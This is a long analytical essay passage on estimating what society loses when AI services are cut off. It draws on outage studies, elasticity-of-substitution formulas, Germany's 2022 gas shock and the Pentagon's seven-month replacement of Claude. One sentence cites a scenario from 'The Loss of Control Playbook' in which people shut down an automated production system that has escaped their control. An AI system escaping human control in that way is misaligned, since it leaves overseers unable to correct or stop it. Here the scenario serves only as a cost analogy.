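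Leaks may have mattered less in large companies. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many firms forbid VPNs on their networks, while programmers who contribute to open projects often work for themselves or for small firms with fewer restrictions. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) later checked whether the ban had reduced AI use. Software for detecting AI-written text showed that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate. This is some of the best evidence from the ban because it shows that AI use fell and that a specific kind of work suffered.

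The 9 percent fall in share prices is much harder to read as lost output, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years. If investors discount future profits at 8 percent a year and expect them to stay level, losing all profit for the month of the ban would lower a firm's value by only about 0.7 percent. Investors presumably expected a longer-lasting loss, such as from years of tighter Italian regulation, unless other news moved the same shares. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after access returned, which fits a lasting loss of confidence. They also found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole. Their result compares exposed firms with less exposed ones, so it can't simply be applied to the whole economy.

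### Heavier users without their tools

In 2023 most Italians could go back to methods they had used a few months earlier. People who have worked with language models for years may find this harder. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. Six were university students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English tutor. The participants recorded each moment when they wanted to use a model, at least five times a day, and gave interviews afterward.

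Some participants put work off. One graduate student said the postponed tasks could start now that the study was over. Some accepted lower quality, and the same student decided emails to a professor didn't need perfect English. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without help, and the tutor rearranged work or stayed late to finish it. They were reluctant to ask colleagues because they feared seeming a burden, although two who did found people more helpful than the models. Several felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

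The study has no comparison group and no measure of output, and its participants knew about the withdrawal in advance. Oh and colleagues chose people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, so the results don't describe workers in general. The results may still understate the worst cases, because people who cannot work without AI are unlikely to volunteer for a study that takes it away, or may volunteer only in an easy week. One undergraduate said they could not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

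The diaries are most useful for showing losses that a count of finished work would miss, such as the tutor's overtime and the imperfect English. A study of a longer cut should record hours and quality as well as quantity. Programmers make similar complaints in surveys. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), 45 software engineers reported slower or harder work when language models were unavailable, but self-reports like these can't show how much slower the work was.

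### The morning of 3 September 2026

The overlapping failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok came closer to a loss of AI as a whole. The companies' status updates record them fairly precisely. Pulsetic reproduced Anthropic's updates in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and OpenAI's in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Ticong compared all three companies' records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

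| Service | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 h 50 min |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min |

Ticong calculates that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Anthropic's. That is the longest reasonable figure. Counting from OpenAI's first notice, at 14:58, gives 78 minutes. By 15:25 Anthropic listed only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as still affected, so users of its other models could probably work again after at most 42 minutes of overlap.

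Gemini may have failed too. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites reports that complaints and failed requests rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google's public record lists no incident that day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also treats Gemini's problems as less certain than the other outages.

Tauschek raises the possibility that when Claude and Grok failed, their users and automated systems moved to ChatGPT and Gemini, and the extra traffic strained those services. If so, the disruption spread because people used their fallback. This would also bias an obvious way to measure the loss, which is to compare Claude's customers with ChatGPT's during a Claude outage. The new users would slow the service for ChatGPT's customers too, so the estimated loss would be too small.

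The loss can also last longer than the outage. A failed request from an AI agent may lose several minutes of work and leave a set of changes half finished, as Tauschek notes, whereas a failed chat message usually loses one reply. After the services recovered, OpenAI warned that some Codex users might have to pair their phones with it again. Ticong adds that software written for one company's model can't switch to another automatically unless somebody has set this up beforehand.

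None of these reports measures what people failed to produce that morning, and no study seems to have measured it either. The closest estimate for the 2025 and 2026 outages is Wu's, described earlier, of a one-third drop in the number of addresses releasing new trading programs on Ethereum. Other researchers have used recent outages to study financial markets, without estimating lost work. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on how individual shares react to news while ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is down. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether AI leads small investors to buy and sell in herds.

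### Why complaints and downtime are not costs

Complaint counts are the easiest data to find, but they can mislead badly because they depend mainly on which website people complain to. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India for 3 September. Pulsetic's page on the same incident shows a peak of 11 user reports an hour, compared with its peak of 185 for Claude, so anyone relying on Pulsetic alone would conclude that ChatGPT's outage hardly mattered.

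Ookla's count of disruption days could rise because a service gained users, even if it became no less reliable. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. The threshold is ten times a service's median daily complaints. According to nocode.tech, a site for people who build software without writing code, Ookla takes this median over the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026. A service that grew a lot during that time could therefore pass the threshold more often simply because more users were there to complain.

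Suppose a service has a median of 100 complaints a day, and an outage leads one user in a thousand to complain. With 500,000 users, the outage produces 500 complaints, too few for it to be counted. A year later the service has 1.5 million users, and an identical outage is counted because it produces 1,500 complaints. The rise from 6 to 51 may partly reflect worse reliability, and it probably also reflects more people noticing when AI fails, but it doesn't show that losses from outages grew eight- or ninefold.

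Downtime is a better starting point. Claude's 39 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026 were more than two days in every five. Yet Anthropic reported that the service that connects other software to Claude was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts this at roughly 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives about 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 for the claude.ai website over a later 90 days. A firm that worked around the clock and produced nothing during 20 hours of downtime would lose just under 1 percent of its output over 90 days, plus any work its agents left half finished.

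Most firms lose less work than they miss during an outage, because people postpone some of it and catch up later. Suppose a team that normally finishes 100 tasks a day finishes only 70 on the day of an outage, then 110 on each of the next two days. The loss is 30 tasks on the first day but only 10 after three days, so a study that stops on the first evening overstates the lasting loss threefold. Using the net loss of 10 tasks as the daily loss for a month-long cut would understate the damage, because nobody can catch up while the AI is still missing, and the work that can wait soon runs out.

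Measured losses can also mislead when users switch to a rival. If half of Claude's users move to ChatGPT within ten minutes of an outage, the measured loss understates what society would lose if every provider were cut off.

The measured loss depends on which output is counted, even when nobody postpones work or switches tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive AI coding tools raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. If losing the tools exactly reversed these gains, commits would fall by 64 percent and releases by 23 percent, so the loss measured in commits would be nearly three times as large. Real losses could be larger if programmers are out of practice.

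An organisation can avoid several of these problems by planning its own interruption. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and seeing whether employees can finish the same task with the fallback. Tauschek would also record how long the switch takes, how good the output is, how quickly the backlog clears and what it all costs. To measure sensitivity with such a drill, the organisation should choose the affected teams at random, give them no warning, and compare them with the other teams for at least a week afterward. To measure the effect of losing all AI, it has to block competing AI tools too. It should also count something that happens many times a day, such as customer requests resolved. Software releases are so rare that Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell a fall of a tenth from a fall of nine-tenths, even with a sample of over 8,000 developers.

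## Scaling the loss up to the whole economy

Outage studies measure losses for particular groups, such as programmers or share traders. To estimate the national loss, economists have to convert those losses into a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Their methods can give very different estimates for the same cut in an input, from under 2 percent of output to nearly all of it. Most of the disagreement is about how well other things can replace the missing input.

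### Cost share times the size of the cut

The simplest method comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a lost input, Hulten's rule is roughly

loss of output = the input's share of costs × the percentage fall in the input

If AI services make up 2 percent of costs and 90 percent of them disappear, the rule gives a 1.8 percent loss of output. The reasoning is that firms buy an input until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so the price shows how much output the economy would lose with one unit fewer.

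That rule works for small losses. A firm that loses 5 percent of its AI can drop the least useful requests, such as summaries that nobody reads. If it loses 90 percent, it also has to drop requests that are worth many times their price. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large shocks like this. The loss then depends on factors that the rule ignores, including how easily inputs replace one another and how industries supply one another. Baqaee and Farhi found that these effects almost triple the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

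When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, and if buyers can't easily switch, its share of total spending rises too. Their corrected estimate therefore multiplies the fall in the input by the average of its share before and after the cut. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives an example for German gas imports, which were worth about 1.2 percent of national spending. If imports fall by 30 percent and the share quadruples to 4.8 percent, the average share is 3 percent and the loss is about 1 percent of national spending, more than twice the estimate from the original share alone.

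### How easily other inputs replace AI

The elasticity of substitution puts a number on switching. If it is 2 and the price of AI doubles relative to everything else, firms cut their use of AI relative to other inputs to a quarter. If it is 0.5, they cut it only to 71 percent, because they have few other ways to do the work. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

Y = [s × a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

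Here Y is output as a share of its normal level, s is AI's share of costs before the cut, a is the share of AI services that remains, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The formula holds labour, machinery and everything else fixed. When σ is 1, it becomes Y = a^s.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes up 2 percent of costs and 90 percent of it disappears, so s = 0.02 and a = 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent on a is −1, which turns 0.1 into 10. The sum in brackets is then 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 = 1.18, and output is 1/1.18, or about 85 percent of normal. The table shows the loss for other elasticities and for a much smaller cut.

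| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if AI falls by 20% | Output lost if AI falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 88% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 90% |

Hulten's rule is close to right for the 20 percent cut unless the elasticity is very low. For the 90 percent cut, the elasticity matters far more than anything else, and the rule is correct only if other inputs can replace AI perfectly.

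Nobody has a good way to measure this elasticity for a 90 percent cut, since the available estimates come from much smaller changes. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking the elasticity against how far the input's share of spending could plausibly rise, which people may find easier to judge.

In the illustration, with an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share of spending would rise from 2 to 17 percent as users bid for the remaining tenth, which is high but imaginable. With an elasticity of 0.25, the share would reach 95 percent, which is hard to believe for a whole economy. Averaging the shares before and after is too crude for a cut this large. At an elasticity of 0.5, it gives a loss of about 20 percent, while the full formula gives 15 percent.

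The cost share is uncertain as well. With the elasticity still at 0.5, the loss from the 90 percent cut is 8 percent if AI makes up 1 percent of costs and 26 percent if it makes up 4 percent. Reliable figures for the actual share are scarce, and most published numbers measure use rather than cost. For example, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that by early 2026 the coding agent Claude Code had signed or written over 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub. For a sense of scale, the rent Anthropic pays for the Colossus 1 data centre is about 0.05 percent of American GDP. A proper estimate would add up what users pay for AI services and what firms spend on running their own models, but exclude the construction of new data centres, because that spending is for future services.

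### Time, adaptation and fallback

Elasticities rise with time. A glassworks probably can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may manage within a year. Sensitivity therefore depends on the short-run elasticity, and vulnerability on the long-run one. Bachmann and colleagues cite a review of energy studies in which the average elasticity for natural gas is 0.18 within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. If AI had the same elasticities, the 90 percent cut would reduce output by 76 percent in the short run and by about 8 percent in the long run.

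These two figures only roughly approximate sensitivity and vulnerability. The short-run figure covers changes over as much as a year, so it already includes some adaptation, and the elasticity on the first day would be lower. The long-run figure leaves out the costs of adapting, such as retraining staff, which vulnerability includes.

The formula fails when AI disappears completely. With an elasticity of one or below, it gives an output of zero, however small AI's share of costs was. That can't be right, since economies functioned without AI a few years ago. The error comes from treating AI services as essential to production. People need the work that AI does, and other people or simpler programs can do some of that work.

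The remedy is to let *a* be the share of the work that still gets done, by surviving AI or by the fallback. Suppose all AI stops and the elasticity is 0.5. Output then falls by 66 percent if the fallback covers 1 percent of the work, by 15 percent if it covers 10 percent, and by 4.5 percent if it covers 30 percent. A modest fallback therefore prevents most of the damage, so measuring it well matters more than refining the cost share.

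A fallback also takes people and equipment from other work. If covering 30 percent of AI's work uses 3 percent of all other inputs, the loss rises from 4.5 percent to about 7 percent.

### Why more code is not as much more software

The amount AI speeds up a task can badly overstate how much output would be lost if AI were withdrawn. The reason is visible in software production, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) treats as a chain: lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and further stages lead to a release. At each stage, somebody has to check and combine the work from the stage before.

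AI speeds up the early stages most. Autocomplete tools, which only help with writing code, raised the number of lines changed by 228 percent, commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. The later coding agents can also write commits and propose changes. With all the tools together, lines of code rise to about 17 times their earlier level, while commits rise by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. If withdrawing the tools exactly reversed these gains, lines of code would fall by 94 percent, about four times the percentage fall in releases.

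Even the number of releases may overstate what users would lose. Monthly releases of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users haven't found them. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a loss could be larger.

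However, reversing the gains gives the right loss only if programmers can still write as much code as they did before AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Code and review are therefore poor substitutes, so extra code soon piles up waiting for reviewers, and a shortage of code would do a lot of harm. With their fitted values and review effort held fixed, ten times as much code raises the next stage's output by 59 percent, while a tenth as much code cuts it by 89 percent.

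The elasticity of 0.25 applies to stages within software production. The elasticity for a whole economy is probably higher, because customers who can't get new software can keep using the old version or spend their money on something else.

### Losses that spread between sectors

A single formula for the whole economy doesn't show which industries lose most. The inoperability input-output model does. Santos and Haimes, in *Input–Output Modeling for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, trace its origins to the work of Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in Economics for tables of what industries buy from one another. Inoperability, as Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, uses the term, is the percentage of a sector's intended production that a disruption affects. The model's equation is

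q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, c\* lists the direct losses from the disruption, and the matrix A\* gives the loss each sector passes on to each of the others.

Take two sectors, AI services and office services such as banking and insurance, again with invented numbers. A cut directly removes 50 percent of AI services. Each 1 percent lost in AI services costs office services 0.3 percent, and each 1 percent lost in office services costs AI services 0.1 percent, because offices place fewer orders. The two equations are

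q(AI) = 0.1 × q(office) + 50%

q(office) = 0.3 × q(AI)

Office services lose 15 percent of their output in the first round. As a result, AI services lose another 1.5 percent, which causes office services to lose another 0.45 percent, and so on in ever smaller amounts. The total losses settle at 51.5 percent for AI services and 15.5 percent for office services. If the two sectors produce 2 and 20 percent of national output, the country loses 4.1 percent of its output, and three-quarters of that loss is in office services.

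The model does not allow for substitution. Losses always spread in fixed proportions, so the model suits the first hours of a cut better than later weeks, when it tends to overstate losses. It is also linear, so doubling the direct loss to 100 percent doubles every result and gives AI services an impossible loss of 103 percent.

Another problem, especially for AI, is that the usual version of the model starts with a fall in demand. Its coefficients show how much less a sector sells when its customers produce less, but a loss of AI services mainly passes from supplier to customer. The 0.3 in the example therefore has to come from evidence about what offices can still do without AI, not straight from a table of purchases.

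### A price for each missing unit

Electricity planners often use a shortcut called the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but did not receive. Multiplying it by the number of megawatt-hours not delivered gives a total cost without a model of the economy.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use this method in *The Loss of Control Playbook* for the three-month blackout scenario described earlier, which covers the European Union and the United States. The two regions use about 6,570 million megawatt-hours a year, or 1,640 million in three months. The low estimate has 5 percent of that missing, at $10,000 per megawatt-hour:

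82 million × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

The high estimate has 15 percent missing, at $15,000:

246 million × $15,000 = $3.7 trillion

The midpoint is about $2.26 trillion. The Playbook's text misprints the low figure as $0.82 billion instead of $0.82 trillion, but the midpoint is correct.

These totals look high for a three-month shortage. The United States produces roughly $7,500 of GDP for every megawatt-hour it uses. Pricing lost electricity above that implies that output falls by a larger percentage than the electricity supply, which is worse than the fixed-proportions case in the earlier table. At $15,000 per megawatt-hour, losing 15 percent of American electricity for three months would cost the equivalent of 30 percent of that quarter's GDP. The two measures needn't match, because the value of lost load can include spoiled food and cold homes, which GDP leaves out. But the prices come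 from much shorter outages.

The estimate also doesn't measure the loss of AI. In the scenario, countries pull AI out of critical infrastructure and public services get worse, but the calculation includes only the cost of the missing electricity. Another scenario in the Playbook is closer to a disconnection, because people shut down a largely automated production system that has escaped their control, and decades of economic disruption follow. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $16.7 trillion, or 15 percent of world GDP, by assuming that GDP would fall as much as it did in the first three years of the Great Depression. That figure comes from an analogy, so it doesn't support the 15 percent in the elasticity example.

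### Germany without Russian gas

Forecasts of this kind are rarely tested, but one was tested in Germany in 2022. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues published an estimate of what Germany would lose if Russian energy imports stopped. Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere, so the main problem was gas, over half of which came from Russia.

They first worked out what Germany could use in place of the missing gas. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only a little of it, leaving Germany short of about 50 percent of its usual supply. Power stations could burn coal instead, which would free up gas equal to nearly 20 percent of the usual supply. Households and businesses would then have to manage with 30 percent less gas.

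A detailed model with 40 countries and 30 sectors gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of national spending. A more cautious check used the simple formula with an elasticity of 0.1, which is lower than most published estimates. If gas makes up about 1 percent of spending and its supply falls by 30 percent, the formula gives a loss of 2.3 percent. The overall forecast was a fall in GDP of between 0.5 and 3 percent.

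German industry expected far larger losses. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6 to 12 percent. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

Russia sharply reduced gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, Germany used about 20 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. GDP shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, but the losses did not spread through the rest of industry. Firms could import products that take a lot of gas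 to make, such as ammonia, instead of the gas itself.

This also helps explain why BASF's warning was so far off. A manager may be right that one plant can't run without gas, but its customers can buy from a plant abroad. The elasticity for a whole economy is therefore usually higher than for any single process. Moll and colleagues point out that lobbying may also have played a part.

The 12 percent forecast was clearly wrong. GDP was roughly flat, so a 12 percent loss would imply that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. The evidence for the forecast of 0.5 to 3 percent is weaker, because gas use fell by 20 percent instead of 30 and the cut came months later than assumed, after Germany had stored more gas. Moll and two colleagues calculate that a cut in March would still have left storage about 25 percent full at the end of the winter, but two of the three had helped write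 the 0.5 to 3 percent forecast.

*Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024) puts the one-year loss from the wider energy crisis at 4 percent of GDP, comparable to the short-run loss during the pandemic in 2020. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that the government and the central bank would prevent further losses from reduced spending. Krebs, an economist who had forecast much larger losses, cited simulations in which reduced spending alone lowered GDP by 2 to 4 percent. GDP also misses some of the harm, because more expensive imports make people poorer even when production doesn't fall. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

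Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast proved correct but adds that good policy was essential, because such models assume that prices can still guide behavior. High gas prices led users who could easily save gas to do so, which left more for those who couldn't. An AI cut might not work that way. If every customer lost 90 percent of their usual service, a hospital would lose the same share as someone making novelty pictures, and the national loss would be larger than the formula gives.

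Germany's experience is most useful for estimating partial cuts, such as the loss of one large AI provider whose customers can switch to others. It is much less useful for estimating the loss of nearly all AI at once, when there would be no foreign supplier to replace it. The cautious German calculation gave a 2.3 percent loss for a 30 percent fall in gas. With the same cost share and elasticity, a 90 percent fall gives an 83 percent loss.

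## Measuring how long society takes to recover

We can learn little about recovery time from short outages, because the provider repairs the service within hours and customers go back to it. After a longer disconnection, people have to restore the work by other means. Any estimate of recovery time must specify what share of normal output counts as recovered, since the last few percent can take most of the time. A claims department might get back to 80 percent of its usual caseload within a week and still need half a year to reach 95 percent.

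### Five stages between the cut and normal output

Recovery time is easier to estimate in stages than as a single number, because different people know about different stages. An IT manager can judge how long it takes to connect a new model but usually can't say how long a regulator will take to approve it.

People first have to notice the loss and work out which functions it affects. This takes longer when the model is buried in a supplier's software than when a chatbot stops answering. The US Department of Defense did not know how much its staff used Anthropic's Claude when it was threatening to drop the model in February 2026. It was asking its commands to find out, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026).

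Next, the organisation switches to whatever fallback is ready, often at lower volume or quality. Then it rebuilds the connections and workflows around the missing system, such as data feeds, stored instructions and automated steps. In regulated or secret work, somebody also has to recertify the result before anyone can rely on it. Finally, the organisation retrains its staff or hires new ones.

Some of these stages can overlap. Connecting a new model usually has to come before certifying it, but training can run alongside both. Recovery time is therefore

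recovery time = time to notice + time to switch + longest chain of remaining stages

The table applies this to an imaginary insurer whose AI system decides most claims. In one column the insurer moves to a rival AI system, and in the other it goes back to having people decide them. The insurer has recovered once it is deciding 95 percent of its normal number of claims.

| Stage | Moving to another AI | Going back to people |
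|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss | 1 day | 1 day |
| Switch to a small manual team | 2 days | 2 days |
| Rebuild connections and workflows | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Recertify | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Retrain or rehire | 2 weeks | 30 weeks |

The stages add up to just over 12 weeks for a move to another AI and just over 34 weeks for a return to people. If the insurer trains its staff on the new model while auditors check it, the move takes about 10 weeks. If it recruits while rebuilding the old procedures, the return takes about 30 weeks. Halving the audit time would shorten the move to another AI by three weeks but would not shorten the return to people, because hiring and training determine how long that takes.

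The scope of the cut determines which column applies. The shorter time applies to a customer of one failed provider only if rivals are still running and have room for new customers. If the cut covers every provider, the insurer has only its people and its simpler programs. Nearly all the evidence on recovery concerns moves from one AI to another, so using it to estimate recovery from the loss of all AI could make society look much more resilient than it is.

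### The Pentagon's seven months without a clean break

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is a rare case of a large organisation replacing an AI system under a deadline, with public forecasts that can be checked against the result. Anthropic had announced a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified networks. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest to install on the Amazon cloud networks the military uses most.

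Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. On Friday 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced measures against the company, and Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. On 5 March, the Pentagon confirmed that it had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

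Officials had already said that replacing Claude would be hard. One told Axios that rival companies were "just behind" on specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Defense One's sources expected to wait three months or longer for an equally powerful tool on the classified networks, and said that fully replacing the capability could take 12 months or more. In a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

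A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called installing a different model "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff had also built a great deal around Claude, which would be harder to replace. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets for weapons, ran on instructions and workflows that people had written with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. Other developers stood to lose agents they had made to sift large amounts of data.

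Users also have to learn a new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, told Scientific American that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement made different ones. An organisation could therefore finish moving its software and still work less reliably than before, which a count of transferred systems wouldn't show.

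One official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs they had previously given to Claude, including searching large datasets. The official did not say how much longer this took, so this account shows that a manual fallback existed but not how good it was.

Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. The outcome remained uncertain for months while the cases went through the courts. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. In a separate case, an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds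 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Part of the measured recovery time therefore reflects reluctance to stop using Claude rather than the difficulty of replacing it.

Substitutes arrived in steps. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the February order. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on those networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The department was still testing replacements in early June (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

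On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. According to a Korean summary of the BBC's report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*), the original target was the end of August, and the work ran about two months late because Claude was part of so many systems. The delay looks more like five weeks, counting from the end of August to the BBC's report.

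| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Defense One's sources: 3 months or longer to regain an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Agreements with seven companies after 2 months; tests still under way after 3 |
| Defense One's sources: possibly 12 months or longer to replace the capability | About 90% moved after 6½ months |
| A defence official: more frontier models widely available on GenAI.mil before summer | ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August |
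| Trump's order: 6 months to phase Claude out | Use ended after a little over 7 months |
| Saunders: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement | About 90% moved after 6½ months |

The removal took about 220 days, roughly a fifth longer than the 181 days the order allowed but less than the year or more that outsiders had forecast. Those forecasts may have been accurate for normal procedure, since the Pentagon could speed up approvals for a change the president had ordered. A hospital or a small bank couldn't count on faster approvals.

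Accounts of when Claude was removed from Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The Korean summary lists Maven among the systems that contained Claude, just after attributing the delay to such systems. This could suggest that Claude stayed in Maven until late in the process, but the summary describes Claude's role there in the past tense and gives no removal date. Michael's statement is more specific, though he had an interest in making the change look quick. Maven's move took at most about four and a half months if "months ago" means at least two, or seven months if Claude stayed until the end.

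Most users kept Claude until a replacement was ready, so neither figure is strictly a recovery time. If the order had cut off Claude on the first day, and each piece of work had resumed only on the date it actually moved, the total loss would have been about 15 weeks' worth of everything the Pentagon did with Claude on classified networks. This estimate assumes that the work moved at a steady pace up to 90 percent and then at a steady pace up to 100. The phase-out avoided most of that loss. A sudden cut might have pushed people to move faster, but they would also have had to rebuild their workflows without the originals still running.

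Michael's 90 percent is also a spoken estimate of how much work had moved, not of how well it was done afterward. He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly about GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing models. Nobody has published a figure that would show whether performance recovered, such as the number of intelligence reports per analyst before and after the change.

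The main limit of this case is that rival models were available throughout. Three other American companies already sold frontier models to the Pentagon, though the military had to bring them onto a different network and rebuild around them. Seven months is therefore evidence about a large, well-funded customer losing one supplier with half a year's notice. It can't show how long the same staff would have needed to return to full output without any AI. Replacing a supplier also takes less time when several others are already connected. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on a single provider for any part of its work.

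### Whether people can still do the work

Recovering from the loss of AI requires people who can do the work without it. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

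Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the centres used AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The 2025 study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

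A drop of a fifth after three months would be alarming for anyone relying on experienced staff as a fallback. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out that it did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients differed in at least one way that makes the fall harder to explain, because the share of women dropped from 62 to 55 percent. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change by itself should have raised the detection rate.

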